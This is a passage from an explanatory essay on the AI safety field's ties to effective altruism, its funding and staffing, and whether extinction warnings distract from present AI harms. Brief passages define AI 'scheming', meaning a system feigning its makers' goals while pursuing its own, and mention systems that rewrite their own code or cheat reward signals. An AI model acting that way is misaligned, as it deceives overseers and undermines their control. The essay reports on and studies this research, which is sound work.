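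Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier on pictures when some are mislabelled. Other groups cover the difficulty of monitoring "black-box" systems, attacks that trick a model with doctored inputs, and robots that do something dangerous while learning. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", holds the papers on machines that rewrite their own code, cheat their reward signal or wipe out humanity. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety largely continues the safety work engineers have long done on aircraft and nuclear power. They think that presenting it as an effort to prevent extinction may exclude people who are committed to safety for other reasons.

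Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method has the opposite bias to Ahmed's. Searching for "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary statistics, and they acknowledge that their search left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where effective altruists publish much of their work. A paper's subject also doesn't reveal why somebody wrote it. One of the influential papers they list describes how OpenAI used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. It reads like product engineering, but one of its authors was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and has worried about an AI takeover for years.

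Both studies can be right. Many people make AI systems safer without any connection to effective altruism, but most of them have probably never lobbied Congress or signed an open letter about extinction. Ahmed's team studied more relevant evidence for understanding advocacy, as opposed to safety research in general.

### Who started the field

Worry about uncontrollable machines is much older than effective altruism. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more efficient, they were coming closer to dominating people. Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's paperclip paper appeared several years before GiveWell and Giving What We Can. So rationalists and a few academics founded AI safety as a research field, and effective altruists later gave it donors and a way to recruit.

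The AI companies' origins are more disputed. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies, and that without the TESCREAL ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". Torres says that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, had a long history in these circles, and that Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI.

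This is evidence about rationalists and people who expected a singularity, but it is weaker evidence about effective altruism. DeepMind was founded in 2010, when Giving What We Can was about a year old and concerned with global poverty. Elon Musk helped to start OpenAI in 2015 because he feared AI, and Open Philanthropy reportedly gave the company $30 million two years later. Google and other investors then put in far more for commercial reasons.

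Anthropic has much closer ties to the movement. Dario Amodei says he is not part of it, but The Standard reports that he was once roommates with Holden Karnofsky, now his brother-in-law, and that Bankman-Fried was an early investor in the company. Longterm Wiki, a site that uses AI models to check its entries, estimates that Dustin Moskovitz invested $20 million to $50 million in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. It roughly estimates that his stake was worth $3 billion to $9 billion in January 2026, and that he had moved $500 million of it into a non-profit vehicle.

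Amodei's denial may well be sincere, since people don't have to share a flatmate's philosophy, but Anthropic would probably have had a harder start without effective altruism. The company's founders knew leading effective altruists, took money from them and shared their main fear about AI. The movement did not found DeepMind, and there is little evidence that it founded OpenAI.

### Who pays for it

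According to Transformer, effective altruists do only a small part of the world's work on global health and animal welfare but dominate AI safety, partly because they made it a priority early. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most non-profits in the field turn to donors who worry about transformative AI. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to organisations, universities and individual researchers working on it.

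AI nevertheless receives a small share of Coefficient's money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, up by more than half on the year before. That implies roughly $650 million in 2024, so AI received about an eighth of the total over the two years. A LessWrong analysis, repeated in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, found almost the same share for 2017 to 2024, about $336 million out of $2.8 billion. The true share may be higher, because Coefficient doesn't publish every grant. Coefficient's budget is so large that an eighth of it can still be most of a small field's income.

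The figures also count against a theory that Ahmed recommends. Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student, distinguishes "public" effective altruism, which stresses causes such as animal welfare, from a "core" that cares about AI and transhumanist ideas. In Ahmed's summary, the respectable causes are a Trojan horse for the contestable ones. The movement's leaders may well care most about AI, but a donor who funded the respectable causes only as cover would be unlikely to spend seven times as much on them as on the contestable ones.

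Smaller donors come from the same circle. Most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for applicants, describes a fund that started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. FTX was briefly one of the field's largest donors. Its Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022, not all of it to AI, but FTX went bankrupt two months later. Non-profits that had relied on its promised grants had to look for money elsewhere, often from Moskovitz's foundation, which made the field more dependent on him.

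AI safety work also gets money from outside effective altruism. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists 11 recipients of a little over $5 million from a fund run by the AI industry's association. Ahmed mentions a pool of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, though she credits the community with getting it started. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's main support came from Schmidt Sciences. AI companies' spending on their own safety teams matters much more than any of these. The companies don't publish comparable totals, but Anthropic and OpenAI pay their researchers with money from investors and customers. Effective altruists therefore fund most independent AI safety work, but a much smaller share of the whole field if company safety teams are included.

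Funders closer to AI ethics also have substantial sums. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 ten foundations, several of them the same, pledged $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. That is $100 million a year, about what Coefficient has lately spent on AI. The comparison is imperfect because the foundations' money is pledged rather than granted, and also covers education and the arts. The ethics side seems to lack coordination at least as much as money. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that most work on AI is practical and well grounded but lacks the money, attention and coherence of the TESCREAL groups.

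In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that once Anthropic and OpenAI are listed, new donors could give about $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of their assets annually. If even a little of that money reached AI safety, the field would depend less on Moskovitz but would have a larger conflict of interest, because the donors would have made their fortunes in AI companies.

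### Who works in it

A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the training and career advice that brings people into AI safety. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gets about four fifths of its funding from Coefficient Giving, according to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, and in 2025 it began to focus explicitly on AGI. Coefficient planned to nearly triple its fund for effective giving and careers in 2026.

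Grants to individuals are small but numerous. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that effective altruism's Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over 16 months. The average grant, about $37,000, is enough for a young researcher to work on a project for several months without a university or employer. A notice shown with the forum post *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10* announces that this fund is closing and that a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff will open, focusing on technical safety and governance.

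Some of this spending is also meant to bring people into the movement. The movement's website advertises Coefficient's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* and lists increased engagement with effective altruism first among the grants' "routes to impact", though that label may be the website's and not Coefficient's. Still, a student who gets a grant, a mentor and most of his friends through one movement will probably absorb some of its views.

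Nobody has a reliable count of how many people in AI safety are effective altruists. Ahmed has met people who wear the movement's merchandise and say they only like the community. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's link to effective altruism. About one in six of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees (52) asked it not to publish reports on their grants. They may have had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy, but outsiders can't check what those reasons were.

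The ties between organisations are easier to see. Transformer reports that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has hired people from Coefficient, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder with ties to the movement. It also reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. By late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, and his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources thought people generally handle such ties in good faith. Other small fields have similar ties, but few involve inspecting such powerful companies and asking the public to trust the results.

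Effective altruists have also paid for staff inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to fund fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's November 2025 report suggests that such placements continued under Trump. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he gave no source. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per fellow, that would pay for 100 fellows a year, or about one for every five members of Congress. This seems high, so relying on his figure would be unwise.

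The practice is old. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and offices with small budgets welcome the help. Outside funding matters if the fellows share more of their funder's views than experts hired with the office's own money would. Berger told Semafor that the longer-term aim was to have expertise ready for regulators. Philanthropists could build it up before governments are ready to regulate, he said, and regulators could later hire the people who have it. This is sensible if nobody else is training them, but an official who inspects Anthropic in 2030 may owe his career to one of the company's investors.

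Effective altruism recruits and trains many of the people who work in AI safety, but they may not stay loyal to the movement, since they often go on to work for companies with their own interests. AI safety is also now popular enough in computer science departments that students enter the field without the movement's help.

### Who decides what it says

Direction is the hardest kind of influence to prove, because people who already agree don't need instructions. The best evidence for it comes from which research topics become popular. Many young safety researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which analyzes a neural network's internal computations to work out how it reaches its answers. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".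 Researchers in natural language processing complained that the newcomers ignored their conferences and rediscovered their methods. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, said academics joined in anyway, partly because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

Transformer blames the field's insularity. Funders and researchers live in a few cities, work in the same few buildings and often date one another, so a handful of ideas can come to dominate without anyone ordering it. Newcomers must win the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, even if they do alignment work for a living. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team, said it was easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. That does save time, but it also makes it harder for outsiders, who are the most likely to spot a shared mistake, to get in.

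An AI system is "scheming" when it pretends to share its makers' goals while pursuing its own. "Lessons from a Chimp", a 2025 paper, compares research on scheming to the attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers who badly wanted the animals to talk read too much into their gestures. The paper warns that people who already fear rogue AI may over-interpret a model's behaviour in the same way, especially when a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. It still takes scheming seriously, and calls for better experiments for that reason.

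Some effective altruists make similar complaints. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a post on the movement's forum, argues that members who call somebody "value-aligned" usually mean that the person not only wants to do good but also shares a set of views that includes longtermism, utilitarianism and rationalist habits of thought. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, which reports a researcher's interviews with 17 AI safety experts, pointed out that nearly all of them seemed to work for AI companies, Open Philanthropy or its close allies and grantees. Even so, some of the 17 disagreed with the standard account of how AI might take over.

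There is also evidence against central direction. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about a year's running costs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. Five months earlier, the centre had organised the best-known public statement on extinction risk. Two years after the grant it was still operating, and Hendrycks was criticising grantmakers' taste in research, so an organisation can evidently lose its big funder and keep making the same warnings. Google DeepMind also cut back some of its interpretability work in late 2025, while the subject was still popular among trainees.

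Commercial interests influence AI companies more than effective altruism does. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. Researchers learned to avoid projects they might not be allowed to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. If effective altruists directed OpenAI's research, the bias would probably favor claims about danger.

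The movement has had to share its influence in government. Wang compares two documents presented as making AI safe. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) counts discrimination as a safety problem and calls for independent audits, while California's bill SB 1047 concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial losses. Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered civil rights and jobs as well as biological weapons. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups that disagree to work together under it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024 made headlines for its emphasis on innovation, but it also had a section on risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, takes that section as a sign of the community's political relevance. Effective altruists'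 allies in Washington did not stop Sacks from getting Trump's first executive order on AI testing dropped in May 2026.

Public advocacy is the part of AI safety that has moved furthest from effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon don't need its grants, and most voters who tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity have probably never read LessWrong, though they may have picked up its arguments second-hand. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that when someone who had absorbed the movement's warnings carried out a violent attack, the protest group PauseAI and other insiders condemned it, while some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated. The article argues that the community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into politics. Effective altruists still strongly influence which questions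 independent researchers study, but they have much less control over what voters and politicians do with the findings.

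## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Many AI ethics researchers think warnings of extinction do damage whoever controls them, because people worried about the end of the world give less attention to present harms such as wrongful arrests. A June 2023 editorial in Nature urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. Critics repeated the complaint in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that AI was already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. Four days later, Ball (2026) made the complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

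### What the argument claims

The distraction argument can be stated as three testable claims: that attention, money or legislative time is limited, that existential risk takes a growing share of it, and that present harms therefore receive less than they otherwise would.

A warning of extinction can reduce the share of news coverage that present harms receive while increasing the amount. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms. Then a famous scientist issues a warning, and they publish 200 a month, 100 on each subject. Present harms have fallen from 90 percent of the coverage to 50 percent, but the number of articles about them has risen from 90 to 100. A critic could accurately cite the fall in share, and a safety advocate could accurately cite the rise in articles.

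Neither figure settles the argument, because the warning's effect depends on what newspapers would have published without it. If they would have kept publishing 100 articles a month, the warning added 10 articles on present harms. But AI may have been spreading so fast that they would have published 150 anyway, with 135 on present harms. In that case, the warning reduced coverage of present harms by 35 articles, even though the number published went up.

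Häggström similarly distinguishes two possibilities. The total attention available may be fixed, so that any attention one field gains is taken from the other, or it may grow because warnings make people take AI's effects more seriously in general.

Even if warnings of extinction were proven to draw attention from present harms, that wouldn't show that the warnings should stop. Whether they are a distraction depends on whether the danger is real.

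### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments on a total of 10,800 members of the public, each of whom took part only once. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

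Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or politics wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording mixed up what AI could do with what it probably would do, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines.

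| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
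| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would look true by chance, so they adjusted the P values.

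The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they made people think it was more capable of doing so. In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

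In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This result helps the critics, though it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall didn't recur in June. The unadjusted P value for June (0.45) implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. The June figures should also be more precise, because each participant rated every statement about immediate risks, while each participant in May rated only one. But none of the June participants were British, so the June results couldn't show an effect confined to Britain.

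The article's title therefore slightly overstates its results. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Häggström also mentions an experiment in which people who had first encountered safety concerns were more supportive of tackling the problems studied in AI ethics, but it had only 82 participants, so it adds little evidence.

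### What a survey of the public leaves out

Participants in these experiments rated each risk separately, so they could give 9 out of 10 to both. But a legislator with time for one hearing, an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but they didn't use the rankings in their main test of the distraction argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer about how institutions set agendas, spend money, choose experts or regulate.

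The exposure was also small. Reading five headlines once, in 2024, is a poor approximation of the news coverage in September 2026. On the 30th of that month, the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) complained that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the story.

### News coverage before 2026

Extinction used to take up little of the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and had a language model, GPT-4o, pick out the harms that each one reported. They found harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About half of these articles (50.6 percent) reported societal risks, such as job losses and election misinformation, and 32.9 percent reported legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and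 violations of privacy. Only 7.24 percent reported existential risks. (One article could fall under several headings.)

Environmental risks came last, at 1.86 percent. The Los Angeles Times column names damage from data centres as one of the harms that warnings of extinction distract from, and on these figures the press did neglect it. But extinction appeared in only one article in fourteen, so it can't have been the main reason for that neglect.

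The study has gaps that matter to the critics. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared. They also excluded six of their twelve categories from the analysis because GPT-4o had classified them badly. One was "Structure & Power", where many complaints about AI companies' power presumably belonged. And they give one average for nearly three years, so readers can't tell whether extinction's share rose after the open letters of 2023.

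Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, looked at change over time in a small sample of 74 opinion pieces about AI, published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risk, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risk, and 32 as about neither. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but pieces about short-term risk increased more. Politicians and NGOs wrote nothing about long-term risk.

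Two of the Swedish pieces suggest how a warning can create coverage of present harms. On 18 February 2023 Göteborgs-Posten published an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it ran a piece titled, in translation, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". That piece was probably a response to the general alarm, if not to the earlier article. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote it, later worked on the study, and her colleagues coded the piece. Warnings of extinction may therefore give someone who complains that they crowd out the real problems space to describe those problems.

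Sweden may be unusual, since *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that coverage of nearly every kind of AI risk differs significantly between countries. But the evidence from America is similar. *Disappointment or hype* (2026), a study of three leading US dailies, concludes that they wrote more about everyday uses and current impacts of AI than about speculative futures.

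According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the proportion of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after ChatGPT's release, and the language of warning became up to three times as common. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining which ones. It is hard to classify such articles as drawing attention to extinction or to present harms, since a reader may think of killer robots or of job losses.

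The difference between share and amount also appears in real data. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports of harm into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others. A theme can lose share while the number of articles about it rises. On its online monitor, the OECD has noted that AI incidents overall seemed to be getting more media attention even as they fell as a share of all AI news. Warnings of extinction are unlikely to have caused that fall, because AI news also includes coverage of new products and investments.

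### The autumn of 2026

Nobody seems to have counted the articles published in autumn 2026 yet. If the Los Angeles Times is even roughly right, the share of the coverage about extinction rose far above 7 percent. Nobody knows whether the number of articles about present harms fell, and the columnists who say the warnings distract from those harms rely on impressions rather than figures.

In at least some cases, warnings of extinction have drawn attention to present harms. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) opened with the talk of catastrophe, then described what AI is doing now to health care, education and war. The Los Angeles Times column did something similar with data centres and jobs, although much of it was about whether AI could kill everyone. Some of this writing would probably have appeared without the warnings, perhaps with more room for the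 harms themselves.

The effect may also depend on the medium. A website can add a story about extinction without removing one about wrongful arrests, but a television programme has a fixed length. Anderson Cooper's interview with Coxon, which Marcus objected to, therefore took airtime from another story, though that story may have been about the economy or the weather rather than AI ethics.

### Legislators

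The most careful discussion of law-making is by philosophers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the critics' argument as the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. They ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

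Swoboda and colleagues mostly disagree with critics who say that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for this than fear of extinction. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill about AI catastrophes but signed several others on problems such as deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order also dealt with present harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits discuss global warming more than habitat loss.

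These examples show that politicians hadn't forgotten present harms, but they are weaker evidence that those harms received as much attention as they would have otherwise. Newsom's office and the legislature spent time on the catastrophe bill, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used that time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want regulators to make companies clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think the effort useless.

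A better study would count hearings, bills and committee time over several years, but surprisingly, nobody appears to have done this for AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, but officials' opinions are only a rough guide to how they spend their time. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, politicians were rushing to propose limits on AI research, so such a study would now have more activity to count.

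### Funders and researchers

The argument looks weakest on money, because the Ford Foundation increased its support for two AI ethics organisations, which is hard to explain if the warnings were driving funders away from the field. In 2021 Ford gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after that year's two big open letters about extinction, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, raising the annual sum from about $333,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. But both organisations have famous founders, and less well-known groups may have done worse. Ford may also have settled on the grants before the letters appeared.

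Whether AI safety takes money from work on present harms also depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. An effective altruist donor who stopped funding AI safety would probably turn to pandemics or malaria rather than a study of racial bias in hiring software. But if a science agency with a fixed AI budget sets aside $20 million for safety, it has $20 million less for everything else in that budget. The critics' concern therefore applies more to public research budgets than to grants from donors such as Dustin Moskovitz.

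Research on AI safety and ethics has grown quickly. Roytburg and Miller found 510 papers on either subject at 12 conferences in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. Even if all 510 papers in 2020 had been about ethics, the number of ethics papers would have fallen only if they made up less than 27 percent of the 2024 papers. From 2020 to 2025, the two fields were almost level, with 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety.

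### How problems are framed, and who is consulted

The critics' best reply is that present harms may get as much coverage as before while readers learn to see them as minor and reporters and legislators turn to different experts. Counting articles and grants would miss this loss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. He also argues, in his September article, that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

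Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly accuses hundreds of claimants of fraud. A reporter could ask the claimants what happened and ask a lawyer what the office owes them, or could ask a safety researcher whether the error is an early sign of machines escaping control. Both articles would count as coverage of a present harm, but only the first would help the claimants get their money back.

There is some evidence for this reply. In Hoes and Gilardi's May experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms no less likely but rated their impact lower. This is the only result in their experiments that favours the critics, and the June experiment didn't confirm it. Reporting rules are a stronger example. According to TIME, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities. An ordinary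 person's wrongful rejection for a loan is unlikely to qualify. But fear of extinction may not be why the threshold is so high, since companies always have reasons to want to report less.

The part about experts is harder to blame on warnings of extinction, because industry dominated the coverage before most people had heard of existential risk. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes research on British news from 2018, in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Disappointment or hype* found that articles were more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. Companies already had reporters' attention, though warnings of extinction may have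 given reporters a second subject to ask them about.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. This may have changed in 2026, since many more people have now heard of AI agents breaking into companies. But if the finding still holds, campaigners who lead with extinction may be wasting some of the attention they get, even by their own standards.

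Researchers could test the critics' reply by counting how often news stories about AI quoted company staff, safety organisations, civil rights groups and people whom AI had harmed, in the six months before and after Coxon's resignation. They could also note whether each story mentioned a remedy available now, such as an appeal or compensation. Witness lists from legislative hearings would provide similar evidence about law-making.

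Interest in AI was growing anyway, so the researchers would need a comparison, perhaps with countries where Coxon's story got little coverage. Suppose the number of civil rights witnesses at AI hearings rose from 30 to 33 in those countries but fell from 30 to 20 in the United States. The critics could reasonably claim a loss of about 13 witnesses, provided no other change had affected one place but not the other. If the numbers rose equally in both, the critics would have to look for the loss elsewhere. Researchers could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with congressional staff and newspaper editors, asking them to divide ten hearings or ten front pages between the dangers of AI instead of rating each danger separately.

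## The case that both camps face the same opponent

Some people think the AI safety and AI ethics camps should be on the same side, even though they may compete for money and legislators' time. In this view, the companies responsible for present harms would also be responsible for a catastrophe, so both camps would gain by campaigning against those companies together.

The fullest version of this argument is *We are fighting a shared battle* (Futerman, 2023). Gideon Futerman, whose field was solar geoengineering, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the handle "Deogin" on 16 March 2023, six days before the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause. Others, such as Seth Baum, had already called for the camps to cooperate, but Futerman cared more about politics than joint research.

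### Futerman's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI harms people only because developers choose to build harmful systems and other people choose to use them.
2. A few companies make most of these choices with hardly any oversight, so their unaccountable power is the root cause of the harm.
3. This is true whether today's models are "stochastic parrots" or close to superintelligence.
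4. Both camps therefore share three aims: to slow or halt the research, to cool the hype, and to make the public and governments examine whether anyone should build advanced AI.
5. They are more likely to achieve these aims together than while fighting each other.

"Stochastic parrot" comes from the paper on language models by Gebru, Bender and colleagues. The term describes a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

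Futerman starts by arguing that building AGI is a choice, because people often talk about it as if nobody could stop it. He also objects to blaming humanity in general, since a handful of companies do most of the work on it. He argues that these companies haven't earned the public's trust. He says that half of OpenAI's safety team left to start a rival, that Google sacked prominent members of its ethics team, and that Microsoft sacked an entire ethics team.

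The essay's most original claim is that it doesn't matter how capable AI is. Even if the models are only parrots, they already discriminate and have contributed to deaths, and they could cause a catastrophe if a government gave them a role in launching nuclear weapons. In that case, grand talk about AGI gives the companies an excuse for the harm they are doing. If superintelligence is close, the research itself might kill everyone before any company has a product to sell.

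In both cases Futerman wants limits on research because he thinks rules about deployment would not be enough. Research on parrots brings companies money and influence, which they can use to get their products approved. A superintelligent system might be too dangerous to keep even in a laboratory.

Futerman tells safety researchers that their critics were right about the companies and have been better at countering hype, whereas the safety community may have sped up AI development. He tells ethics researchers that safety techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and Anthropic's Constitutional AI have made products less offensive. In the first, developers train a model to give answers like those that people rated highly. In the second, a model revises its own answers to fit written principles. He adds that the fear of extinction gives a campaign urgency, and that regulating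 research would spare ethics researchers from having to respond to each harmful product after its release.

He proposes methods ranging from newspaper articles and protests to control over the computing power companies need for training. He wants governments to use competition law and to make companies liable for what their models produce. He would support copyright suits, and thinks human rights suits might work as they have over climate change. He wants safety researchers to stop relying on their technical work, but not to drop it.

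### The geoengineering precedent

To show that a coalition can stop a technology, Futerman points to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. He says a coalition much smaller than the one he proposes halted its development for at least ten years. He also mentions genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, which campaigners have restricted in some places.

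The main example now looks weaker. *Solar geoengineering for profit* (Bruggink, Low and colleagues) reports that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles for the stratosphere. It was the largest venture investment so far in a company of this kind, and it went ahead despite campaigners' efforts to secure an international agreement not to use the technology. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) also describes growing investment. The coalition may have delayed the technology by a decade, and a delay that long would be valuable to someone who expects AGI within five years. But it did so when few investors expected to make money from dimming the sun, whereas investors expect to make a great deal from AI.

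A commenter called keller_scholl raised a related objection under Futerman's essay, arguing that governments had allowed those other technologies to stall because they didn't consider them a core national interest, whereas the United States and China both want to lead in AI. He thought persuading two rival superpowers to give up a militarily useful technology while tensions were rising would be unprecedented. Futerman replied that bioweapons might be a precedent. He also argued that general-purpose models might be less useful to armies than narrow systems, and that governments might not tolerate private companies that threatened their power.

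The reply about armies looks weak after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude. The reply about governments has held up better, but it is less comforting than Futerman may have intended, because a government that resents a company's power over AI may want that power for itself.

### Other versions of the common opponent

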